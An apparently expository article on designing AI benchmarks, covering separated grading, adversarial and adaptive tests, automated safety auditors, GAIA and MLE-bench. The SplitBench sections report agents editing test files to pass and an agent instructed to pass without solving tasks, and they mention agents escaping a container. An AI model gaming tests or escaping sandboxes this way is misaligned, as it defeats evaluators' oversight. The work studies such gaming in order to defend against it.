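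$$o_j = R(c, u_j), \qquad \text{pass if } J(o_j, a_j) = 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The evaluator fixes every $u_j$ and $a_j$ before the agent starts, so the agent's trajectory can affect the grade only through $c$. Two agents may read different files and run hundreds of different commands, but the interpreters they write receive the same 109 expressions. The grading is therefore a static test of the program, even though the agent's work in writing it is an interactive evaluation.

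SplitBench divides the 109 expressions into four groups and runs each group in its own fresh container, so nothing left behind by one group can affect another. Where the original test uses random inputs, the scorer generates them from a secret number that the operator chooses for each run. Some tasks don't require running any code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find the best chess moves for a board shown in a picture, and the scorer reads the agent's file and compares the moves with the expected ones.

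Separating grading from the rest of a task also makes a benchmark easier to correct. SplitBench stores the returned values, so anyone who has them and the reference answers can recompute a grade without running the agent again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect the same separation. A change to the instructions or the agent's container raises the first number and requires new runs, while a change to the scorer raises the second and requires only regrading. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates the first release under this system, version 4.0, to August 2026.

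### Tasks that can't be reduced to files

Houlamy and colleagues had one Claude Opus 5.5 agent convert each task and another check the conversion for faults until it found no more. The reviewing agent eventually approved 180 conversions, but it had first found faults in 173 of them, including at least one security problem in 67, so a single attempt would usually not have been enough.

They converted 180 of the 202 tasks: 68 of 89 in Terminal-Bench and 112 of 113 in DeepSWE. At public prices, this cost about $3,000 in total. The median was about $10 per task, but the mean was $17 because some tasks cost far more. These costs exclude the coordinating agents and some later corrections.

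Eight of the 22 failures had practical causes. Four tasks were too large to package, one needed too powerful a machine, and two had reference solutions that failed the tasks' own tests. In the eighth, a safety filter stopped the model doing the conversion. SplitBench excludes the other 14 by design, and all of them come from Terminal-Bench.

| What the task involves | Tasks excluded | What the collected files leave out |
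|---|---|---|
| Special privileges or system folders | 5 | The rights and settings of the original machine |
| A speed target | 4 | How long the program takes to run |
| A running process as the result | 3 | What the process holds in memory |
| Results outside any fixed folder | 2 | Work that lies outside the folders SplitBench collects |

The speed targets are a clear case of grading dependence. An evaluator can store the answer "ace" in advance, but not a program's running time, which depends on the machine and on what else is running. SplitBench also can't rely on a time measured inside the container, because the agent's code may control everything there.

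A running process is also tied to its machine by what it holds in memory. For example, if a task asks for a server that remembers its visitors and the server keeps their names only in memory, the names are lost when the container stops, even if its program files are correct. Harbor's separate grading has the same limit, since it can check copied files but not running processes.

The other two exclusions depend more on SplitBench's own rules. Its grading containers have no special system rights, and it doesn't preserve file ownership or most permission settings. A more permissive framework could grade some of these tasks, but it would give untrusted code more power. Collecting files from the whole machine would capture results outside a fixed folder, but it could also copy altered tools that SplitBench is designed to leave behind.

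The length of the agent's run is not among the reasons tasks were excluded. DeepSWE's tasks are long, but only one failed to convert, because its reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests. Dependence on feedback during a task therefore did not prevent separation at the end, but dependence in grading did when the task ended with something other than files.

Evaluators can sometimes save the state of a system as a file. Terminal-Bench 3.0 sends the agent's results, including database snapshots and images of whole virtual machines, to a separate grading container. A later framework could use such files to grade some tasks that SplitBench excludes, but they wouldn't capture every property of a running system. For example, a database snapshot doesn't show how quickly the database answered queries.

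### Agreement with the original graders

A converted test is useful only if it still measures the same thing. To check this, Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt every converted task twice under each grader. They then gave the other grader a copy of the files from each attempt. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%.

In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added its own. The original grader ran whatever test files the agent left, while SplitBench ran the benchmark's. In five others, the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. The last involved a program whose parts ran in a different order each time, so the same files could pass one run and fail the next. SplitBench therefore gave the better verdict in at least five cases.

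The comparison excludes five tasks whose original tests check something that copying the files doesn't preserve, such as a server the agent left running. It also excludes 26 attempts at other tasks, including seven in which SplitBench wrongly rejected the agent's files because they contained links to other files. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, the agreement rate would be 98.2%.

Agents may not do equally well under both systems, even when the systems agree on the same files. SplitBench allows connections only to approved sites and turns off the model provider's web search, which could make tasks harder. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in its two runs.

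| Agent | Original graders | SplitBench | Tasks attempted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 | 180 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 | 179 |

Sonnet passed two more tasks in total under SplitBench, and GPT passed ten fewer. GPT's two SplitBench runs differ by six tasks, so chance may account for much of its drop. Neither agent took noticeably longer.

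The high agreement has another explanation besides careful conversion. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench keeps the original handling of regression tests, which check that existing features still work. There can be thousands of these tests, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. The scorer accepts their reported results instead of comparing values. An agent's code could therefore falsify a report to hide that it broke an existing feature, but this alone would not earn a pass, because the scorer still checks the requested feature by value.

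### An agent told to pass without solving the task

Ordinary agents mostly try to solve their tasks, so Houlamy and colleagues also tested SplitBench by instructing Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing grade without doing the work. It made two attempts at each task, one with a general description of SplitBench and one with both the description and the task's grading code. The reference answers were hidden in both attempts.

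| Result | Description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed without the requested implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |

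With the grading code, the agent passed in 25% of its completed attempts. None of the 307 completed attempts in the two columns succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. If the attempts were independent, the success rate of such attacks is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The result covers only one attacking model, whose own safeguards stopped 53 further attempts.

The attacker was also told not to try to escape from its container. SplitBench assumes that agents cannot escape their containers, but agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped from one in July 2026. Stronger isolation would reduce this risk without changing how SplitBench grades.

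While converting the tasks, the agents wrote 429 attacks to test their conversions. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but that was guaranteed, because Houlamy and colleagues included a conversion only if it rejected every attack written for it. The 230 acceptances are more informative, because they show that an attack designed for a particular task often worked on its original grader.

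A direct comparison would need equal numbers of attempts against both systems. Houlamy and colleagues tried to attack the original graders in the same way, but the model's safeguards stopped 264 of 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 (74%) passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. The attempts that finished may not be typical, so the original graders' failure rate on all tasks could be quite different from 74%.

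### What separation can't fix

Most of the attacker's passes came from tests that check too little. These weak tests affected 34 tasks: 29 of the 68 converted from Terminal-Bench and 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. The true number of tasks with weak tests is probably higher, since the attacker had at most two attempts per task. Terminal-Bench also had more tasks that don't end in files. SplitBench deliberately keeps the original tests, so it inherits their weaknesses.

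*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports a separate audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tests can be too lenient, some instructions are too specific, and software outside the benchmark may change after its release. Terminal-Bench 2.1 contains the paper's corrections, which raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The agents stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958. This suggests that the defects barely affected comparisons between agents that were trying to solve the tasks. An agent that looked for weak tests could still have gained an advantage.

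Separate grading also can't hide answers that are already public. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE publish their tests, so a model may have learned the answers in training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently did with the Bach chorale task. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. Version 3.0 gives agents open internet access but tells them not to look up solutions, an instruction its maintainers call "surprisingly effective". SplitBench restricts the sites an agent can visit, but a permitted site may still contain an answer.

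To protect against both routes, an evaluator has to keep the test inputs and reference answers unpublished from the start. SplitBench's scorer code contains neither, so the evaluator can publish the code for inspection and withhold only the data.

The scorer also has no information about how the agent reached its result. An agent asked to repair a faulty sorting function may replace it with a new one, and the program may still return all the right values. The three passes without the requested implementation are a more serious case of the same problem. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *BenchShield* that a separate grading environment removes most of several kinds of exposure, but that no form of isolation ensures that a pass means the agent did the intended task.

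Reviewing the transcripts could reveal some of these cases. SplitBench keeps a record of every request to the model, and Hamin and Edelman recommend AI tools to help people search such records for cheating. Houlamy and colleagues want a person to decide whether an automated review's findings should change the grade, because the agent writes much of the transcript and could mislead the reviewing program.

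### Professional software and running systems

SplitBench covers only two coding benchmarks. Houlamy and colleagues note that agents operating a computer or browser pose a harder problem, because the result of many of their tasks is the state of a running system. For example, an agent might have to leave an application open with certain settings, without saving a file that contains them.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, avoids much of this problem by asking for finished products such as spreadsheets, 3D models and reports. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it with more than 250 industry experts. Each task runs on a virtual machine with four folders:

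- `input` holds the material for the task.
- `software` holds the applications.
- `output` is the only folder where the agent may leave its work.
- `reference` holds the correct results, and the agent has no access to it during the run.

This layout separates the work from the answers much as SplitBench does, but the barrier is weaker. The reference folder is on the same virtual machine as the work, whereas SplitBench never sends its answers to a container that runs the agent's code.

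For 88.5% of the published task types, the evaluator copies the result to another computer and scores it there. For the other 11.5%, the scoring program runs on the virtual machine where the agent worked, usually because it needs software that is hard to move, such as a licensed engineering package. SplitBench is designed to avoid scoring on a machine the agent has used.

Some tasks in Agents' Last Exam also show how an evaluator can test interactive software without relying on the state the agent leaves it in. In one, the agent has to rebuild a computer game. The scorer can play a fixed sequence of moves in both the rebuilt game and the original, then compare the maps and the characters' attributes. As with the ABS expressions, every agent's product receives the same inputs, which the evaluator can choose before the agent starts.

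The scorer still can't easily check how the agent reached its result. Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but agents often used command-line scripts instead. Some tasks therefore require a screenshot of the software in use. This file gives the scorer some evidence about the process, although the agent supplies it.

Sun and colleagues keep most of their tasks private so that web scrapers cannot collect the answers for training. Of the 1,490 tasks, they have published 150 and keep 1,017 private, while 323 await quality checks. They plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and retire old ones. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rates by field on the full collection had a correlation of 0.89 with those on the public tasks, so outside researchers can use the public set to estimate where an agent is strong or weak.

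## Tests that change in response to the model

SplitBench gives every agent's program the same test inputs, which the evaluator fixes before any agent starts. In other tests, people or programs write or choose each question based on what a model has already got wrong. The questions may be ordinary ones with fixed answers, but the set of questions depends on the model.

### Writing questions until a model fails

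Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a web platform on which people try to fool a current model, called the target. It collects questions in rounds:

1. A person writes an example with its correct label and immediately sees the target's prediction.
2. If the prediction is wrong, other people check the label.
3. The organisers train a stronger model on the collected examples and begin the next round against it.

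For the hate-speech task, trained analysts wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and the target model was confirmed to have misclassified 43.9% of them. The platform began with classification and with questions answered with a passage from a text, because it is easy to tell when a model gets these wrong and harder to decide whether a summary has failed.

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) use a language model to write most of the tests. Each test in their tool, AdaTest, pairs a sentence with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not call "I am a racial minority" negative. From about seven existing tests, GPT-3 generates dozens more. AdaTest runs these on the target model and shows a person the ones the model fails or nearly fails. The person keeps the valid tests, which GPT-3 uses as examples for the next batch. One user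 found a serious error in four steps. The target model's confidence that a sentence was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.60 for one about snails, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool for writing tests from templates. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface like Dynabench's. They always used AdaTest after the other interface, so practice may explain part of that difference.

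### Feedback between questions

If $M$ is the target, a round of Dynabench produces the set

$$D_M = \{(x, y) : M(x) \neq y \text{ and other people confirm } y\}$$

The target's outputs determine which questions enter $D_M$ and influence what people write next. But a model that takes the test later can't change the questions by answering them. The feedback occurs between questions or rounds, not within a question.

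In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a model has 20 turns to explain a strange story by asking a judge yes-or-no questions. The 46 stories and their hidden explanations never change, but each reply from the judge depends on what the model has just asked. None of the six models solved any of the stories without asking questions, while the best solved 30.4% when it could ask them.

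Al-Lawati and colleagues list Dynabench and AdaTest as doubtful cases for their encoded format. They are right about a round in progress, since nobody can encode a question that hasn't been written yet. A finished round is an ordinary list of questions and labels, so an evaluator can encode the questions or keep the labels on a server. Dynabench instead releases its data openly, so later models may train on questions that were new to the target model when people wrote them.

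### Adversarial NLI as a frozen test

A finished round can be separated like any other fixed test, but it may not be a fair test of other models. The best-known example is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), three rounds of natural language inference collected by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019). In one item, a passage defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. Asked to contradict the passage, a writer produced "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model wrongly answered that the statement followed from the passage. Two people checking the label disagreed with each other, and a third agreed with the writer.

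Writers had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in the others. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, with 1,000 in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third. The targets were BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019.

| Round | Target | Examples that were confirmed errors | Target's accuracy on the finished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 0.0% |
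| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 20.4% |

BERT scores zero on the first test because that test consists entirely of its errors. In the later rounds, writers tested each example on one of several copies of RoBERTa with different random starting points, and the other copies sometimes correctly answered a question that one copy got wrong. Their accuracy is still well below the 33% expected from guessing. Fewer than one in ten of the writers' examples produced a confirmed error, so the low scores are poor evidence of how often these models fail in general.

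Nie and colleagues also tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had the same task training, on the older datasets SNLI and MultiNLI. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| MultiNLI | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| ANLI round 1, written against BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| ANLI round 2, written against RoBERTa | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| ANLI round 3, written against RoBERTa | 28.8 | 22.1 |

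RoBERTa does better than BERT on both ordinary tests and far better on the questions written against BERT, but worse on the questions written against RoBERTa. Chance could explain the gap in round 2, but probably not the one in round 3.

Frozen tests can also miss faults in other models. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests built against Microsoft's sentiment classifier and ran them on Google's. Tests on most topics revealed failures immediately, but those about immigration revealed none. One more round of suggestions found some, including "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier labeled negative. The enlarged set found no failures in Amazon's classifier, but another round found one with "I am a DREAMer".

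### Fewer errors or different errors

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that such tests reward a model for being different from the target, even if it is no better. Suppose models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator keeps only the 100 that A got wrong. A now scores zero, and B's expected score is

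$$1 - P(\text{B is wrong} \mid \text{A is wrong})$$

If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B scores about 90%. If it shares half of its errors with A, it scores 50%. Both models are equally accurate on the full set, so these differences come entirely from how the evaluator chose the questions.

Bowman and Dahl warn that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the target's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes. They add that keeping only the questions the target gets wrong can remove whole skills that the target has already mastered, so the test would not reveal that a later model lacks them. They prefer a better static test, with more varied questions, more reliable labels and enough items to detect small improvements.

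Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to examine the problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Paying people to write adversarial questions for every model would have been expensive, so they mainly filtered four existing datasets with a program called AFLite. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, then removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right.

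Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on the filter. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model being ranked, almost every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose.

Part of the instability may be noise. If the remaining questions are so hard that every model is close to guessing, a few lucky answers can change the models' ranking. The filter was also more likely to keep questions whose labels the original annotators had disagreed about, so some of them were probably ambiguous or mislabelled.

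Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, where RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, while most other models scored around chance. They could compare only two target models in the human-written sets, too few for a firm conclusion about that method.

These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller today, but the calculation with models A and B doesn't depend on model size. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) repeated the warning that writers may concentrate on a few properties of the target. It also noted that most Dynabench tasks still had no human scores, which makes it hard to tell a difficult question from a bad one.

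Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models as targets at once, and testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as on good static tests. This makes the questions less specific to one model, but they concede it can't guarantee a fair test of models that don't exist yet.

### Comparing scores from live rounds

An evaluator therefore has to choose between a frozen round, which gives every model the same questions but is still aimed at the original target model, and a live round, which adapts to current models but gives each one a different test.

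One way to compare models in live rounds is to measure how often people fool them. Nie and colleagues point out that this works only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. In ANLI, for example, the target model in round 3 had more training than the one in round 2, but the confirmed error rate rose from 8.07% to 8.60%. Round 3 had added passages from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia passages, the only kind in round 2, the rate fell to 6.92%.

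Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each of several systems. If the same people attacked every system in the same period, the results would be easier to compare. But the cost would grow with the number of systems. An ANLI example already cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

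### Choosing the next question from a fixed bank

Computerised adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, avoids much of this dilemma. Each answer affects which question comes next, but every question comes from a bank that exists before the test begins. The evaluator first estimates the difficulty of each question from the results of earlier test-takers. A common model gives the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ as

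$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The program then picks the unused question that would be most informative at the current estimate of $\theta$:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2 \, P_j(\theta)\,(1 - P_j(\theta))$$

The product of the last two factors is largest when the chance of success is 50%. A question reveals little about the model's ability if the model is almost certain to get it right or almost certain to get it wrong.

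Suppose a bank has five questions with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with $a_j = 1$. The table shows the test for a model that gets every question right and for one that gets every question wrong. The ability estimate after each answer is the most probable value, assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Question | All correct: estimate so far | Difficulty chosen | All wrong: estimate so far | Difficulty chosen |
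|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 2 | −0.84 | −2 |

At an estimate of 0.40, the question with difficulty 1 has an information value of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the one with difficulty −1. The first question is the only one both models answer, but their results are on the same scale because the evaluator calibrated all five questions beforehand.

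Hofmann and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), using existing results from other models to calibrate the questions. On MMLU, they report more valid and less variable scores with one-fiftieth as many questions.

An adaptive test that draws its questions from a bank can still have its inputs separated from its outputs. If the test asks three questions from a bank of five, there are 60 possible sequences, but the evaluator only has to encode the five questions. Each question must start a new conversation, because its stored cache would be wrong if the model had already read other questions.

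Hiding the answers on a server protects them less in an adaptive test than in an ordinary one. If the server sends a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, whoever submits the answers can work out which were right. The server therefore needs strict limits on attempts, or the evaluator has to run the model itself. A leaked question also does more harm in a short test, because a model that has memorised it will seem more able than it is and will get harder questions next.

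### Automated auditors

In current safety tests, another language model often writes both the questions and the follow-up questions. Petri, released in October 2025 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an auditor model a written instruction called a seed, such as to find out whether the model being tested, the target, will report wrongdoing at a fictional company. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user and invents the results of the target's tool calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception.

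*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool that measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. One model turns a description of the behaviour into many scenarios, another acts them out with the target, and a judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

| | Petri | Bloom |
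|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the test | The seeds, the choice of auditor and judge, and the scoring criteria | The behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and the settings |
| Written during the test | The target's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results | The scenarios, then the same three things |
| Main use | Finding unexpected behaviour | Measuring how common a known behaviour is |

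In both, later messages in a conversation depend on the model's earlier replies, as with the simulated customers in τ-bench. Bloom can also generate different scenarios each time it runs. Neither has a stored list of correct answers, because the judge has to read the conversation to score it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. The scores amount to far fewer than 1,086 independent observations, because the judges read the same transcripts and the auditors used the same seeds. Each auditor ran each seed only once, so the scores don't show how much a second run would differ.

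Anthropic advises readers to use Petri scores mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour. A lower score on a newer version of Petri may also reflect a change in the test. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, Claude models mentioned less often that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. But several models also took less unprompted action, probably because some of them overlooked opportunities that were now less obvious.

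Gupta and colleagues provide more evidence about repeatability from running Bloom on 16 models and four behaviours, with three separate sets of 100 conversations for each combination. Elicitation rates mostly varied little between sets. Scores for individual scenarios were less stable. They were similar each time for scenarios that almost always or almost never provoked the behaviour, but could be high or low for those in between.

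Changing the models that run the test has a larger effect. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues told a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, then measured how much higher it scored than the unmodified model. The difference was about one point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about six with the other models. Scores also depend on which model judges the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it judged the same transcript again, but GPT-5 often did.

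Gupta and colleagues also checked whether rankings stay the same when the settings change, using a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same ranking, was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths. It was only 0.38 when the evaluating model's reasoning effort varied, which is compatible with chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three was much less certain. Repeating a Bloom test with the same settings gives similar rates, but the ranking of models with similar scores may depend on the settings.

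A model gains little from memorising old transcripts when the auditor writes new conversations each time. The greater risk is that it learns to recognise the test. *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri, includes more than 170 public seeds and is developed by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that took over the project. Gupta and colleagues warn that models may recognise tests more often if Bloom's conversations enter training data. An evaluator can keep new seeds private, but a developer that hosts the model being tested may still see the resulting conversations.

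For exact comparisons, Bloom can give every model the same single message. That makes the test static, but the auditor can no longer follow up on an answer. Replaying the auditor's messages from one model's conversation to another model would preserve the later messages, but they might not fit the new model's replies, as happened with QuAC's recorded questions.

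## Research and engineering tasks whose answers change or can be looked up

Petri and Bloom have no stored answers, so a judge has to read every conversation. GAIA, a set of research questions, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, do have stored answers, although an agent may work for hours before it submits anything. Al-Lawati and colleagues list both as doubtful cases for their format because, they say, correctness depends on the trajectory. The papers that introduced the two benchmarks don't support this claim. In both benchmarks, the evaluator fixes the correct answers before the agent starts, and the scorer compares only the finished answer with them. However, the web that GAIA's questions rely on can change, and so can the meaning of MLE-bench's medals.

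### GAIA's stored answers

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, present 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. People got 92% of them right, while GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. Here are three of the questions in shortened form:

| Question | Stored answer | What fixes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the NIH website? | 90 | The dates of the trial, January to May 2018 |
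| How far above or below the US butterfat standard is the ice cream in this picture, in percent? | +4.6 | The standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020 |
| Which astronaut in a certain NASA group had spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? | White; 5876 | The date of the count, August 2023 |

An agent may open two pages or fifty, but the scorer sees only its final answer $\hat{a}$. It gives a point if

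$$N(\hat{a}) = N(a)$$

Here $a$ is the stored answer, and $N$ removes unimportant differences in formatting. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade the path because several paths can lead to the same answer and there is no simple way to grade them. They suggest that people or models could grade the agent's plan in future, which would add the grading dependence the benchmark now lacks.

The claim about trajectories may come from confusing the agent's answer with the reference answer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes correctness on GAIA as "inherently stochastic across runs", because agents retrieve live web results and chain many steps. An agent might answer 90 in one run and 60 in the next, depending on what it found, but the reference answer is 90 both times.

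GAIA's answers are also short enough to hash. The prompt specifies a number, a few words or a list, without units, articles or abbreviations, and hashing needs an agreed format like this. The hash of a small number, such as the enrolment figure, is easy to crack. The answer to the astronaut question is harder, because at one minute per hash, trying ten surnames with every number of minutes up to 100,000 would take almost two years on one core.

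However, publishing a hash of the answer could help an agent cheat. If an agent found five possible enrolment figures, it could hash all five and submit the one that matched. Keeping the answers on a server that limits attempts prevents this. Mialon and colleagues published all the questions but withheld 300 of the answers, and they run a leaderboard that scores submissions.

Anyone willing to do the work can still produce an answer key for GAIA's 300 test questions. People needed from 6 minutes for the simplest questions to 17 for the most complex, so one person could answer all 300 in at most about 85 hours. Researchers also often avoid the questions with hidden answers, as some do with GLUE. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses GAIA's 165 validation questions, whose answers are public, and *SCOPE* (2025) uses the same questions because the test answers aren't public.

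### When the evidence changes

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay, partly because information would disappear from the web. They tried to use sources that would last, and often specified a date or page version in the question. A date keeps the stored answer correct, but the evidence can still go offline. If the NIH removed its page about the acne trial, 90 would still be correct but agents could no longer find it there. A model tested after the removal could score lower than an equally capable model tested before it. A fixed document collection, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, would prevent this.

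Sources can also disagree. *OWL* (2025) discusses a GAIA question about a 2015 paper on computer menus. Only one of the paper's authors had published before, and the question asks for the title of that author's first paper. The annotator found an answer by following links from a university's archive, but other reputable sources lead to different, equally defensible answers. The scorer accepts only one title whichever source the agent uses, so the question is ambiguous, but correctness does not depend on the agent's path. This example is still the best case for saying that it does, since an agent can be right according to the source it consulted. To catch ambiguous questions, two further annotators independently answered every GAIA question. They confirmed 68% of the questions as written, and the rest had to be corrected or removed.

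A stored answer can become wrong if the question doesn't specify a date. WebQSP, an older set of factual questions, includes "Who is the president of Peru now?" *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found that the reference answer was still Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Asking who was president in 2014 would keep the answer correct, but the question would no longer test whether a model's knowledge is current.

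An evaluator who wants to test current knowledge has to keep updating the answers, and any errors in the source data carry over into them. Reviewers of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, traced 30 errors, 35% of all they found, to outdated or incorrect source data. Most of these involved company filings, whose figures change every quarter.

### How MLE-bench awards medals

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle contests into tasks for agents. Each contest requires a program that learns from data and makes predictions, for example about how fast mRNA vaccines degrade.

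1. The agent receives the contest's description and data, and has up to 24 hours to work.
2. It trains its own models and submits a table of predictions.
3. The scorer compares the predictions with held-out labels, using the measure from the original contest.
4. The scorer looks up where this result would have placed on the contest's final human leaderboard. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% earn at least a bronze medal. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% do.

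Two agents that submit the same table get the same score, however they produced it. The labels exist before the agent starts, so an evaluator can keep them on a server or give them only to a separate grading program. Hashing wouldn't work, because most submissions are partly right and a hash can only show whether two tables are identical. The data can't be released as a model's internal numbers either, because the agent has to read it to train a model.

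Whether a submission is allowed does depend on how the agent produced it. The predictions must come from a model that the agent trained, not from the agent's own knowledge. A language model checks the logs for violations. Another program compares the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions and disqualifies the submission if it is more than 60% similar to any of them. Neither kind of cheating can be detected from the held-out labels, so a fair result requires both the labels and a record of the run.

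Agents can check their table's format as often as they like. The checking program never reveals a score, so an agent can't use it to reconstruct the labels the way an attacker can with a leaderboard.

Kaggle often keeps a contest's test data secret even after the contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The labels in the new test set are hidden from the agent, but anyone can download them, so a model may have seen them in training. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could continue the data table from Kaggle's well-known Titanic contest.

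Chan and colleagues tested whether remembering the contests raised GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with versions rewritten to disguise the contests. This suggests that recognising a contest didn't help GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now. An evaluator who wants labels that are actually secret needs new contests or Kaggle's cooperation.

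### What a medal means

The human leaderboards in MLE-bench are copies from 2024, so the score needed for a medal doesn't change. But the human teams and the agents often face different test data. Suppose a contest measures accuracy, the new test set has 1,000 rows, and an agent gets 80% of them right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

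All the human teams predicted the same rows, so an unusually hard set would have hurt all of them. An agent that predicts different rows can gain or lose a medal by chance if the teams near the medal threshold are less than a point apart. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. This makes a large systematic difference unlikely, but luck can still affect the result of a single contest.

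Agents can also use methods that didn't exist when people entered the contests. In 2024, the best agent in the original paper won medals in 16.9% of attempts. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 43.56% on the same 75 contests. *EurekAgent* (2026) won medals in six of seven contests, but these came from the set that Chan and colleagues rated least complex, so the figure isn't comparable with the other two. The rise from 16.9% to 43.56% is progress on a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't show that an agent would win a medal in a new contest, where its human opponents would have the same modern tools.

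### Questions about events that haven't happened

The answers in GAIA and MLE-bench exist somewhere, so they can leak. A forecasting question avoids this by asking about an event that hasn't happened yet. ForecastBench is a benchmark made up of such questions. An invented example:

> Asked on 1 March: Will the port of Saltby reopen before 1 June?
> The model answers with a probability of 70%.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The model above scores 0.09 if the port reopens in time and 0.49 if it doesn't.

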